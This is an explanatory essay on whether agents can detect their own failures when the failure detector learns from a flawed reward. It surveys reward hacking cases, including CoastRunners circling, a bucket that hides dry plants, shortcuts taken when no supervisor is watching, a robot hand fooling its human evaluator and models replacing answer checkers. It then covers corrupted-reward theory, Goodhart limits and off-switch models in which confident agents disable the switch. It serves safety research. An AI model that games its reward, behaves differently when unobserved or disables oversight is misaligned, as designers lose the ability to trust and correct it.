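# Can an agent detect its own failure when it learned what failure is from its reward? The second-order specification problem

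## The problem and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that get more of it. Designers choose the reward to represent what they want done. If they choose badly, the agent can collect a lot of reward and still fail at the task. If the agent also learned to detect its own failures from that same reward, its failure detection may have the same flaw.

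The usual example of a badly chosen reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game whose aim, as most people understand it, is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other players. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

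The signs that the boat was failing were all in the game. It caught fire, crashed, and never crossed the finish line. To notice that it was failing, the agent would have needed a standard by which these things counted as failure. Its training had supplied only the score, and by that measure it was doing better than people do.

The reward, R, is the number that training pushes the agent to increase. Intended performance, U, is how well the agent does by its designers' real standard, which the agent does not observe. For the boat, R is the game score and U is something like its finishing time and position. A policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action from what it observes. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come from the current situation. The grader is the rule, test, learned model or person that issues the reward or judges success.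 A failure detector is any part of an agent whose output signals that the agent is failing or stuck.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has no separate failure detector. The nearest thing to one is its value estimate, and a designer could wire an alarm to it that goes off when predicted reward drops. In the lagoon this alarm would not go off, because the targets keep reappearing and the boat keeps scoring points. If somebody then steered the boat out of the lagoon and around the course, an accurate value estimate would fall, since finishing the race normally scores less than circling, and the alarm would go off during the only driving the designers wanted. OpenAI did not build such an alarm, so this is a deduction from the definitions, not a finding.

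### Where reward and intended performance differ

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the distinction between R and U precise. It presents a set of test environments from DeepMind, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function, written R*, that it does not. R* corresponds to U. When the two functions are identical, Leike and colleagues call the task a robustness problem, in which the agent has the right target and must reach it under difficult conditions. When the functions differ, they call it a specification problem.

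One of the specification problems is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. U is clockwise motion around the track minus counter-clockwise motion. An agent that steps off an arrow tile and back on earns as much as one that completes laps. In a 100-step episode, it can enter the tile about 50 times and earn about 150 points, before subtracting one point for every step, while its U stays near zero. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to shuttle back and forth.

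In a second environment, the agent should keep tomato plants watered, and its reward is the number of plants that look watered to it. If it walks into a certain cell, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. Both algorithms learned to go there and stay. Anyone looking at the screen could in principle have told the boat in the lagoon from a boat in a race, but the tomato agent's observations no longer include the dry plants once the bucket is on. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is "supposed to know" that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, like switching on a sprinkler. They concede that judging an agent by a function it never sees can seem unfair, but they answer that real deployments are likely to put agents in this position, and that designers want an agent to follow the spirit of an objective where its letter is wrong.

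They also make a point about self-correction that much of the later argument depends on. An agent with a robustness problem gains by overcoming it, because a more robust agent collects more reward. Specification problems do not tend to correct themselves in this way, because "a faulty reward function does not incentivize the agent to correct it." For example, if the boat leaves the lagoon by chance and heads for the finish, its score drops, and further training makes that choice rarer.

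A third environment shows that evidence about U is not enough if the reward gives the agent no reason to act on it. A shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and only in those does the agent lose 30 points of reward for stepping on the tile. U includes the penalty in every episode. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so its experience contains a fairly plain record of what the designers object to. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

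The remark has a limit, because exploiting some flaws in a reward function reduces the agent's later reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Minecraft in which an agent found that it could click on an item in the recipe book, close the inventory at the right moment, and have the item appear without crafting it. The reward function counted the item as obtained. But a phantom crafting table can't be used to make tools, so the trick cut the agent off from all later rewards. The paper suggests that an agent that already reaches those later rewards often enough will drop the trick, because the trick then loses it more reward than it gains. The agent in this case had not got that far. Later rewards would not correct the boat's behavior either, because staying in its lagoon earns more reward than finishing the race.

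OpenAI's proposals for the boat all bring in information about U from outside the score: demonstrations by human players, human judgments of how an episode went, or a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That is plausible, but an agent can exploit a human grader too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object under human evaluation. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The designers needed an outside check, meaning a test of success whose evidence the agent was not trained on and cannot alter. The human evaluator met neither condition, because the verdicts were the training signal and the hand controlled what the camera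 showed.

### Capability failure, specification failure and being stuck

In a capability failure, R and U are both low because the agent cannot do the task. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, an agent learns to reach a goal worth 50 points by crossing a bridge over lava, and the test moves the bridge by one cell. In the test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points per episode and A2C −78.5, and in some runs the agent headed straight for the lava. Any detector that monitors reward would catch this failure.

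A specification failure is high R with low U. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. They call gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend specification gaming, though reward hacking is now the more common term. The fault need not lie in the reward formula alone. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification, and defines misspecification as the gap between what the designer intended and implemented. CoastRunners fits this wider definition well, because points for targets would probably have done no harm on a course where the targets did not come back.

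An agent is stuck when it keeps acting without getting closer to the intended result, whether or not the reward shows it. Some of the lava-world agents bumped into the same wall for a whole episode and lost a point at every step, so the reward clearly showed the failure. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, an agent playing *Pokémon Red* was also stuck, but its reward did not show it. Its designer had rewarded it for screens it had not seen before, hoping that it would explore. The starting town had animated water, flowers and people walking about, whose changing combinations counted as new screens, so the agent stayed there. When the designer raised the threshold for novelty, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

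Some cases fall in between. *Stuck in Place* (2026) examines agents that plan their way through a maze using a learned model of how the maze behaves. On a medium-sized maze, in two of the conditions tested, 41 to 55 percent of the failures were idle, meaning the agent moved less than a tenth as far as in a typical successful step. The agent was minimising a score, and the model predicted the score for staying put almost exactly, so model error did not explain the idling. Simple plans would have brought the agent closer to the goal, but none of them lowered the score, so it stopped. The score could have been used to detect that the agent had not arrived, but not to work out which way it should go.

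Engineers who build agents from language models use rougher definitions of being stuck. The software around the coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder after five identical tool calls (requests to run a command or read a file) in a row. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) sets the threshold at three. These rules do not come from the agent's reward, so they cannot inherit its flaws, but they detect only exact repetition. The labelling instructions in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) also cover an agent that has made no "meaningful progress" for several steps. This definition would cover the boat and the flower-watcher if the model applying it had the right idea of progress, but it would cover neither if that idea came from the game score.

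### The first-order and the second-order problem

The first-order specification problem is that R can be high while U is low, so an agent trained on R can end up failing by its designers' standard. The second-order specification problem is that a flawed signal also specifies the agent's failure detector, which can then miss the failures that the signal causes. How much the detector misses depends on its inputs and what it was trained on. In the extreme case, a detector that receives only the reward must give the same output for two runs with identical rewards, even if their U differs greatly.

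The first-order problem has several accepted names, including misspecification and specification gaming, but the second-order problem has none. Exact-phrase searches turn up no earlier use of "second-order specification problem" in this sense, and most of the relevant work uses other terms. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) comes close, describing training runs that go wrong while every routine measurement looks normal. In one kind, reward rises as the model drifts away from what people prefer, and only fresh human judgments reveal the drift. The paper is more about the engineers' instruments than the agent's own. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* approaches the problem through overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in ways that do not carry over to new data. *RLVP* (2026) deals more directly with the agent. It reports that a model acting as its own critic is almost blind to certain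 rule violations, such as overwriting a file it has not read, even when given the rules.

The second-order problem matters in practice largely because designers often cannot simply write better rewards. Dharna and colleagues give the example of *NetHack*, a dungeon game in which winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore train agents on the game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Their catalogue collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, good and bad, from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some concern foundation models, the large models trained on broad internet data. Dharna and colleagues conclude that these models still exploit loopholes despite having absorbed a good deal of human common sense, and that greater competence can make the exploits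 worse.

Anecdotes don't show how common reward hacking is, and measured rates vary considerably. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9 percent of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A zero on one benchmark covers only the exploits that benchmark offers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models three times on each of twenty tasks and saw at least one attempt at reward hacking on eighteen of the tasks. It also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported earlier. Counting exploits also takes judgment. On one task, *Coding or Cheating?* flagged every model for inspecting the build configuration, then decided that this was ordinary engineering because the task was to repair the build. The 92,761 entries that *RH-Detect* (2026) draws from eleven public datasets include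 cases in which a model replaces the function that checks its answer with one that always passes.

One of the newer cases in the catalogue also bears on the second-order problem. Researchers built a reward model from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in *NetHack*, and used it to train an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent passed the environment's check for success in 40 percent of attempts, which no earlier method had managed. When the researchers looked at the runs, they found that it had never left the first level. It hunted down a yellow mold and ate it, which made it hallucinate, so the monsters around it changed their appearance at every step. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the check registered that the Oracle was next to the agent. A failure detector trained on that check's results would have learned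 to treat the hallucination as success.

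## Theory: what a failure detector learned from reward can and cannot see

A designer can make an agent signal its own failures without collecting new data. The designer can compute the signal from the agent's value estimates, train it together with the policy, or train it separately on verdicts from the grader that issues the reward. All three methods tie the detector to the reward, but the detector learns to report something different in each case.

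### What the detector learns to report

The simplest detector is an alarm on the value estimate, like the one imagined earlier for the boat. This estimate, also called the value function, is learned from the rewards that actually arrive, as Steven Byrnes notes in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), a post in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. The alarm therefore signals that the agent expects less reward than some reference level. A variant detects surprise by signaling when the reward received is lower than predicted. It stops signaling once the agent has learned what to expect, even if that is a stalled engine.

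Alternatively, the designer can give the policy an extra output, such as a "stuck" flag, and train it end to end. The same updates then adjust both the agent's steering and the flag to raise reward. The flag's meaning depends on what happens when the agent raises it. If nothing happens, the flag doesn't affect reward and its value can be arbitrary. If raising it restarts the race, the agent learns to raise it whenever a restart increases its expected reward. If the designer penalizes restarts to discourage false alarms and sets the penalty too high, the agent will never raise the flag, however stuck it is.

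The detector can also be a separate model with its own training signal, such as a classifier that predicts from recordings of past runs whether the grader passed them. Its labels come from the grader, so it learns to predict the grader's verdicts, although it looks more independent because nothing in its training favours a high score. Even if it is well calibrated, so that nine in ten of the runs it gives a 90 percent chance of success do pass, we still don't know how many of those runs the designers would have passed.

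These descriptions assume that the detector has learned its signal well. A detector that has learned it badly can catch failures that a well-trained one would miss. Suppose the classifier saw only early runs, from before the boat in CoastRunners started circling in the lagoon. Every run that passed would have crossed the finish line, so the classifier might have learned to look for that. It would then correctly flag the circling boat as a failure, but only by luck. Further training on the grader's verdicts, which now include passes for circling runs, would teach the classifier to pass them too.

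### The boat, with numbers

The numbers in this constructed example are invented, except that circling scores 20 percent more than finishing, roughly as in CoastRunners. The agent has learned that the best available return (the total reward from one run) is 120. Its detector flags any run with a return below 110, which is 10 less than the best.

| Run | R | U | Detector | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
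| Finishes the race | 100 | 1 | flags it | no |
| Circles in the lagoon | 120 | 0 | stays silent | no |
| Engine stalls | 30 | 0 | flags it | yes |

The detector catches the capability failure, misses the specification failure, and flags the one run that the designers wanted.

Changing the margin helps only partly. With a margin of 25, the detector flags any return under 95, so it passes finishing but still misses circling. No single cutoff can flag circling and pass finishing, because it would have to be both above 120 and at or below 100. Flagging any return outside the range from 90 to 110 would give all three correct verdicts, but whoever writes that rule has to know that a good race earns about 100. That knowledge might come from the scores of human players, but it is not in the agent's own returns.

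The same detector would have worked before the agent discovered the lagoon. Its best learned return would have been 100 and its cutoff 90, so it would have passed the finisher and flagged the stall, and a designer who tested it then would have found no errors. The discovery raises the reference level, and from then on the detector is wrong about both finishing and circling.

The end-to-end flag makes the same mistakes. Suppose that raising it erases the current run, starts a new one and deducts 10 points. An agent that can score 120 by circling then gets 110 by restarting. That is more than the 30 it would get by carrying on with a stalled engine or the 100 it would get by finishing the race, so it learns to raise the flag in both cases and never while circling. If the grader passes every run that scores at least 100, the separate classifier does somewhat better because it flags only the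 stall, but it misses the circling, as the other two designs do.

Small gaps in reward are enough to cause the problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses several DeepMind gridworlds, including one where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box straight down into a corner is irreversible and carries a hidden penalty. That route scores 45 on reward but 35 on true performance, while a detour that leaves the box movable scores 43 on both. A detector with the boat's margin of 10 would flag neither route, and one with a margin of 1 would flag the safe detour.

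In another of these environments, a tile has a 50 percent chance of freezing the agent in each episode, and a button disables the tile. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone and accept the interruption. Pressing the button requires a detour, so without an interruption, this unsafe route earns 38 and the safe route earns 42. A detector tied to reward could therefore flag the unsafe route correctly. But a frozen agent never reaches its goal, so the detector would also wrongly report failure when the agent accepts an interruption.

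### Two worlds with the same rewards

The boat example depends on its numbers, but a more general argument does not. Imagine two worlds that contain the same game, with the same screen, physics and score. In the first, the designers want the boat to finish the race. In the second, they are making a target-hitting game in which the race course is scenery, and they intend the boat to circle in the lagoon.

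An agent trained in either world gets the same observations and rewards for the same actions, so the same training procedure produces the same detector. That detector is wrong in the racing world if it does not flag circling, and wrong in the target world if it does. Randomising does not help, because a detector that flags circling with probability p errs with probability 1 − p in the racing world and p in the target world, and one of these is at least one half.

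No detector trained only on these observations and rewards can be right in both worlds, but a given detector may still be right in the actual one. If a designer who knows the boat is in the racing world builds in the rule that it should cross the finish line, the detector will be right because of the designer's knowledge. Byrnes makes the related point that many value functions fit the same history of rewards. An agent that has been caught every time it lied cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying.

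Separating the two worlds therefore requires either prior knowledge that rules one of them out or data that would have been different in the other. A large language model might already have such knowledge. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives its models only a text version of the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, without describing the objective, the reward or what counts as safe. If a model acts as the designers intended from its first move in such a setup, it must have learned this in earlier training. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds data to the gridworlds in the form of a one-bit danger signal. A single bit can separate two worlds, but it has to depend on U, because a danger signal computed from the score would be the same in both.

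### A formal model of corrupt reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a theorem with the same structure. They begin with the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Then they split the reward in two. Each state s has a true reward, Ṙ(s), and the agent observes

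R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a corruption function that can distort the reward differently in each state. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Over a whole run, the observed rewards add up to R and the true rewards to U.

The first example is CoastRunners. The corruption function leaves the reward alone on most of the course and raises it on the loop, where the true reward is zero. In another example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The model treats programming bugs, faulty sensors, badly chosen rewards and deliberate tampering alike, because in all of them the agent observes a reward that differs from the true one. This is harder to handle than ordinary noise, which averages out over many visits, because the boat gets the same wrong reward every time it returns to the loop.

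Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for its world would. The agent knows only a class of worlds that it might be in, so they consider its regret in the worst of them. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem: if the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

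The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function first undoes this reversal, then distorts the reward as before. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way. If it collects G of true reward over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any agent could collect in the original world. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible agent in the original world, the theorem follows by choosing the original world where M − m is largest.

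Everitt and colleagues conclude that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption. This is slightly stronger than the inequality they prove, which allows one agent's worst case to be up to twice as good as another's. They also call the result unsurprising. If anything may corrupt the reward in any way, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. A robot that distrusts the reward it observes in the shower and bakes cakes instead has no better reason to trust the reward for cakes. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that a designer must state how the reward and the goal are related.

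They themselves assume that corruption is limited. Some states may be known to be safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. They sometimes make the task easier still by also assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay where it is, and that high true rewards are common.

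Even all of this together is not enough for an agent that learns only from its reward. Everitt and colleagues compare an idealised agent that maximises observed reward with a more careful agent that assigns probabilities to the possible worlds, treats observed reward only as evidence, and maximises expected true reward. They construct a class of worlds with at most two corrupt states in which both agents can have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. For ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

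The careful agent fails because, after exploring everything, it settles on the state whose observed reward seems the best evidence of high true reward. The class contains a world with exactly the same observations in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Corrupting two states is enough to make this swap. In this setting, knowing that up to two states may be corrupt does not help the agent find them, because nothing it observes can show which they are. The agent avoids this failure only if its initial probabilities are so even that no state comes out ahead.

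A small gridworld experiment shows how much observed reward can mislead a failure detector. The grid has one goal tile with a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile that displays a reward of 1 but is worth 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.009. Another agent explored first and then chose at random among tiles with an observed reward above a low threshold. It averaged 0.838 observed and 0.378 true, although its results varied widely between runs. A detector that compared average observed rewards would have flagged the second agent as the failing one.

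### Feedback about other states

Part of the difficulty is that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state displays a high reward, the agent can't check it against information from another state. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can also receive information about the reward of another.

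Their smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. If the agent can instead see the rewards of both states from each state, and it reads 0 and 1 both times, then the true rewards must be 0 and 1. Any other pair would require both states to be corrupt, and the agent knows that at most one is.

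More generally, an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the readings are wrong, so the majority is correct. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret goes to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the observation condition only when there is no corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state.

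Everitt and colleagues think two sources of feedback could meet this condition in practice: stories, which can describe almost any situation from anywhere, and careful human evaluations that the agent receives in the laboratory. They are less confident about agents that infer the goal by watching a person act, because the person's actions are mostly informative about nearby states and the agent may misperceive those actions where it most needs them. They construct a case in which such an agent cannot distinguish a person who prefers a corrupt state from one who is trying to leave it.

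The result assumes that an error depends on the place from which the agent observes, so it applies well to some of the earlier failures and badly to others. It fits the tomato-watering agent of Leike and colleagues, because the bucket corrupts what the agent sees from one cell, and reports about the plants gathered from other cells would outweigh that view. It fits CoastRunners poorly, because the game's scoring rule would value the lagoon at 120 no matter where the agent checked it from. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the limit. They write that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions, and that without any assumption an agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way. More readings from the same grader would not help the boat, but a person who has watched the lagoon and knows what the race is for would, because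 that person's judgment does not depend on the score.

### Whether a perfect predictor of reward is desirable

Byrnes presents a dilemma that casts doubt on whether a detector that predicts reward should be as accurate as possible. In AI safety, an agent is called outer-aligned if its reward matches what its designers intend, and inner-aligned if its learned value function matches its reward. If the value function predicts reward perfectly, it will assign an enormous value to wireheading, a plan in which the agent hacks into its own reward mechanism and sets the reward to infinity, and the agent will carry out that plan. If the predictions stay imperfect, the value function does not match the reward, so the agent is inner-misaligned by definition.

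The case against perfect prediction assumes that the agent can tamper with its reward, that it considers doing so, and that its predictions are accurate for a plan it has never tried. An agent that has never tampered has no direct experience of the reward that tampering would bring, so ordinary training does not guarantee accuracy there. Real agents may never get near the limit that the dilemma describes. But even without tampering, accurate prediction of R lowers U wherever the plan with the highest reward is not the intended one. In the boat example, a perfect predictor assigns 120 to circling and 100 to finishing, so an agent that follows it circles.

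The case against imperfect prediction is weaker. An inaccurate value function is misaligned with the reward by definition, but not every inaccuracy is harmful. A value function that assigns 80 to circling and 100 to finishing is 40 points off about circling, but an agent that follows it still wins races because it values finishing more.

Byrnes's own answer is to judge an update to the value function by whether it brings the function closer to the designer's intention, rather than by its accuracy. He accepts that an update in favour of wireheading would improve the function's predictions, and so count as better inner alignment, but he still does not want it. This answer seems right, and it resolves the dilemma, since a designer had no reason to want perfect prediction of a flawed reward. But it gives no way to tell good updates from bad ones. Any data that could do so would have to carry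 information about U, by the two-worlds argument. Byrnes says that preventing the bad updates is still an open problem. He has some hope for interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, because it could connect the designer's intentions directly to the agent's goals.

One commenter on Byrnes's post prefers the accurate predictor and argues that large datasets encoding human values can produce a reward robust enough to prevent most reward hacking. The commenter would therefore accept a small risk of wireheading rather than a value function that has drifted away from a good reward. This preference makes sense if the reward is that good, because errors in predicting it are then mostly errors about U as well. Accurate prediction doesn't help when the reward has a flaw that nobody has noticed.

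Suppose a developer is choosing a failure detector from two classifiers, the one that happened to learn about the finish line and one that predicts the grader's verdicts perfectly. If the developer chooses by accuracy on new verdicts, and the new runs include circling, they will discard the classifier that catches it.

### Whether the breaking point can be located in advance

A designer who cannot trust the detector might try to stop training before the reward goes wrong. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict when that will happen. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

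They call the measure that training optimises the proxy, M, and what the developer wants the goal, G. The discrepancy is ξ = M − G. They model strong optimisation by keeping only the candidate models whose proxy score is in the top fraction α, and ask what happens to the correlation between M and G as α shrinks. In the mathematical results they draw on, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the answer depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme discrepancies, selecting for a high proxy score keeps helping. As extreme discrepancies become more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scorers are increasingly the models with the largest discrepancies.

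Nobody can write G down as a formula, so nobody knows the tail of ξ. Without knowing the tail, nobody can tell which case applies or where the proxy fails. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many aspects that a proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

This is partly right, as a second constructed example with the boat shows. Suppose that out of a thousand policies, 990 finish the race with scores between 80 and 100, and ten circle and score 120. A policy drawn at random from the top half by score will finish the race 98 percent of the time. A policy drawn from the top 2 percent is as likely to circle as to finish, and one from the top 1 percent always circles. Somewhere between the top half and the top 1 percent, score stops being a good proxy for finishing,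 but we cannot tell where from the scores alone, because the ten scores of 120 could come from exploits or brilliant races. If 200 of the thousand policies circled, even a draw from the top half would pick a circling policy 40 percent of the time.

The conclusion is too strong, though, if it means that no safe setting can be chosen beforehand. Everitt and colleagues prove a counterexample using an agent that does not take the highest reward it can find. It visits every state, then chooses at random among those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there. This is called quantilisation. With the assumptions about easy environments from above, and at most q corrupt states out of N, the threshold can be fixed in advance at

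δ = 1 − √(q/N),

and the average regret per step will be at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. The designer does not need to know which states are corrupt, or what the true reward is in any of them.

But the designer does need to know q and that well-rewarded states are plentiful. One experimental grid has 25 tiles, one of them corrupt, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and bounds regret at 0.36. But only one tile has a high true reward and most of the rest are worth 0.1, so the assumption that well-rewarded states are plentiful fails and the bound does not apply. The agent averaged a true reward of 0.049, when staying on the goal tile would have earned 0.9. With four goal tiles and the same threshold, it averaged 0.765. For CoastRunners, Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilising agent would need to give up only about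 20 percent of its score to choose from a large range of winning policies. This holds if ways of winning far outnumber ways of circling, which cannot be determined from the score either.

So the claim that a designer cannot locate the breaking point is best read as applying only when the designer knows nothing about how the proxy and the goal differ. Maier and colleagues include a condition of this kind in their abstract, which refers to gaps that lack a mathematical characterisation. They also acknowledge that the underlying results hold only for specific families of distributions. The weakest step in their argument is inferring that nobody can know the discrepancy because nobody can write down the goal. People can judge individual outcomes without a formula for what they want, and a developer could collect such judgments at increasing levels of optimisation and track how the gap grows.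 These estimates could still miss extreme discrepancies, which are rare in a sample taken before strong optimisation, so the breaking point is hard but not impossible to predict.

Their suggested remedy is to stop optimisation early, leaving a safety margin, or to restrict the model's capacity. This has a similar difficulty, because a developer without an estimate of the breaking point cannot tell whether a given stopping point comes before it. Stopping earlier probably lowers the risk, but by an unknown amount.

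A failure detector would only need to notice that training has passed the breaking point, not predict it. A detector that measures only the proxy, M, cannot do even this, because M keeps rising. Occasional measurements of G could reveal its fall, but only after it has begun. That delay is acceptable for a boat in a video game, but Maier and colleagues are worried about systems that would by then be resisting correction.

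## Theory: doubt about the objective, and whether the regress ends

An agent can treat its reward as evidence about an objective it does not know, rather than as the definition of success. Such an agent could be cautious or ask a person when it has little evidence, even if its reward is high. But it needs a rule for turning evidence into beliefs about the objective, and someone has to specify that rule too.

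### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She designs the reward for maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. She didn't think of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot maximising that reward may drive straight through any lava on its map.

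Inverse reward design gives the robot the reward that Alice wrote, the environment she had in mind when she wrote it, and a set of candidates for the true reward. The robot assumes that she chose her reward because it leads to good behaviour in that environment. If w̃ is the reward she wrote, w* is a candidate for the true reward, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(βV),

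where V is the average true reward, according to w*, that a robot following w̃ would collect in M̃. A larger β means that the robot expects Alice to make fewer mistakes. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to work out how probable each candidate is.

Alice's environment had no lava, so candidates that differ only in how they value lava all have the same V. Her choice of reward is no evidence for one over another, so the robot keeps its initial beliefs about lava. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it thinks crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A short path to the target crosses the lava and is otherwise worth 8, while a detour that avoids the lava is worth 4. The short path is then worth −2, 8 or 18, which averages 8.

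A robot that maximises the average therefore drives through the lava. Doubt about the reward alone does not change its plan, because planning under a range of possible rewards gives the same result as planning with their mean. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −2 with 4 and takes the detour, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their inference with worst-case planning.

They tested the method on maps that were 5 percent lava and counted the runs in which the robot touched it. The cautious robot touched lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally, even when it had only raw measurements of the terrain and no feature that marked lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. In a variant that modelled reward hacking, two sensors agreed about the terrain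 in training but disagreed about some new tiles in the test. The literal robot went to tiles that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went where both sensors agreed.

This lets the agent detect failures that an alarm on reward would miss. The short path has the highest reward by Alice's formula, but the candidates give it different rewards from one another, which is a warning. But worst-case planning also keeps the robot away from good things that are new, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better than avoiding everything unfamiliar.

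### Letting a person switch the agent off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out an action it is considering, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The boat in the lagoon can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that its designers want it to hit targets, in which case circling is worth 10. It gives a 30 percent chance to their wanting a race, in which case circling is worth −20. Its options are:

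- Circle without asking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Ask a person who knows which game it is: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The agent asks because the person will stop it if circling is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision depends on U, so the agent can use it to distinguish the two worlds that looked identical from the reward. A switch that triggered at random would not give the agent this information, so the agent would have no reason to leave it working.

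The benefit of asking shrinks as the agent grows more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that its designers want targets hit, circling without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the 70 percent agent will still ask unless the person is wrong more than about 46 percent of the time, but the 99 percent agent will stop asking if the person is wrong more than about 2 percent of the time. *The Off-Switch Game* compares this to a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

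Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. An agent with no idea what people want is of little use to them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose from. The agent's uncertainty needs to match the evidence, and how much uncertainty the evidence supports again depends on the rule for interpreting it.

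### When the rule for learning is wrong

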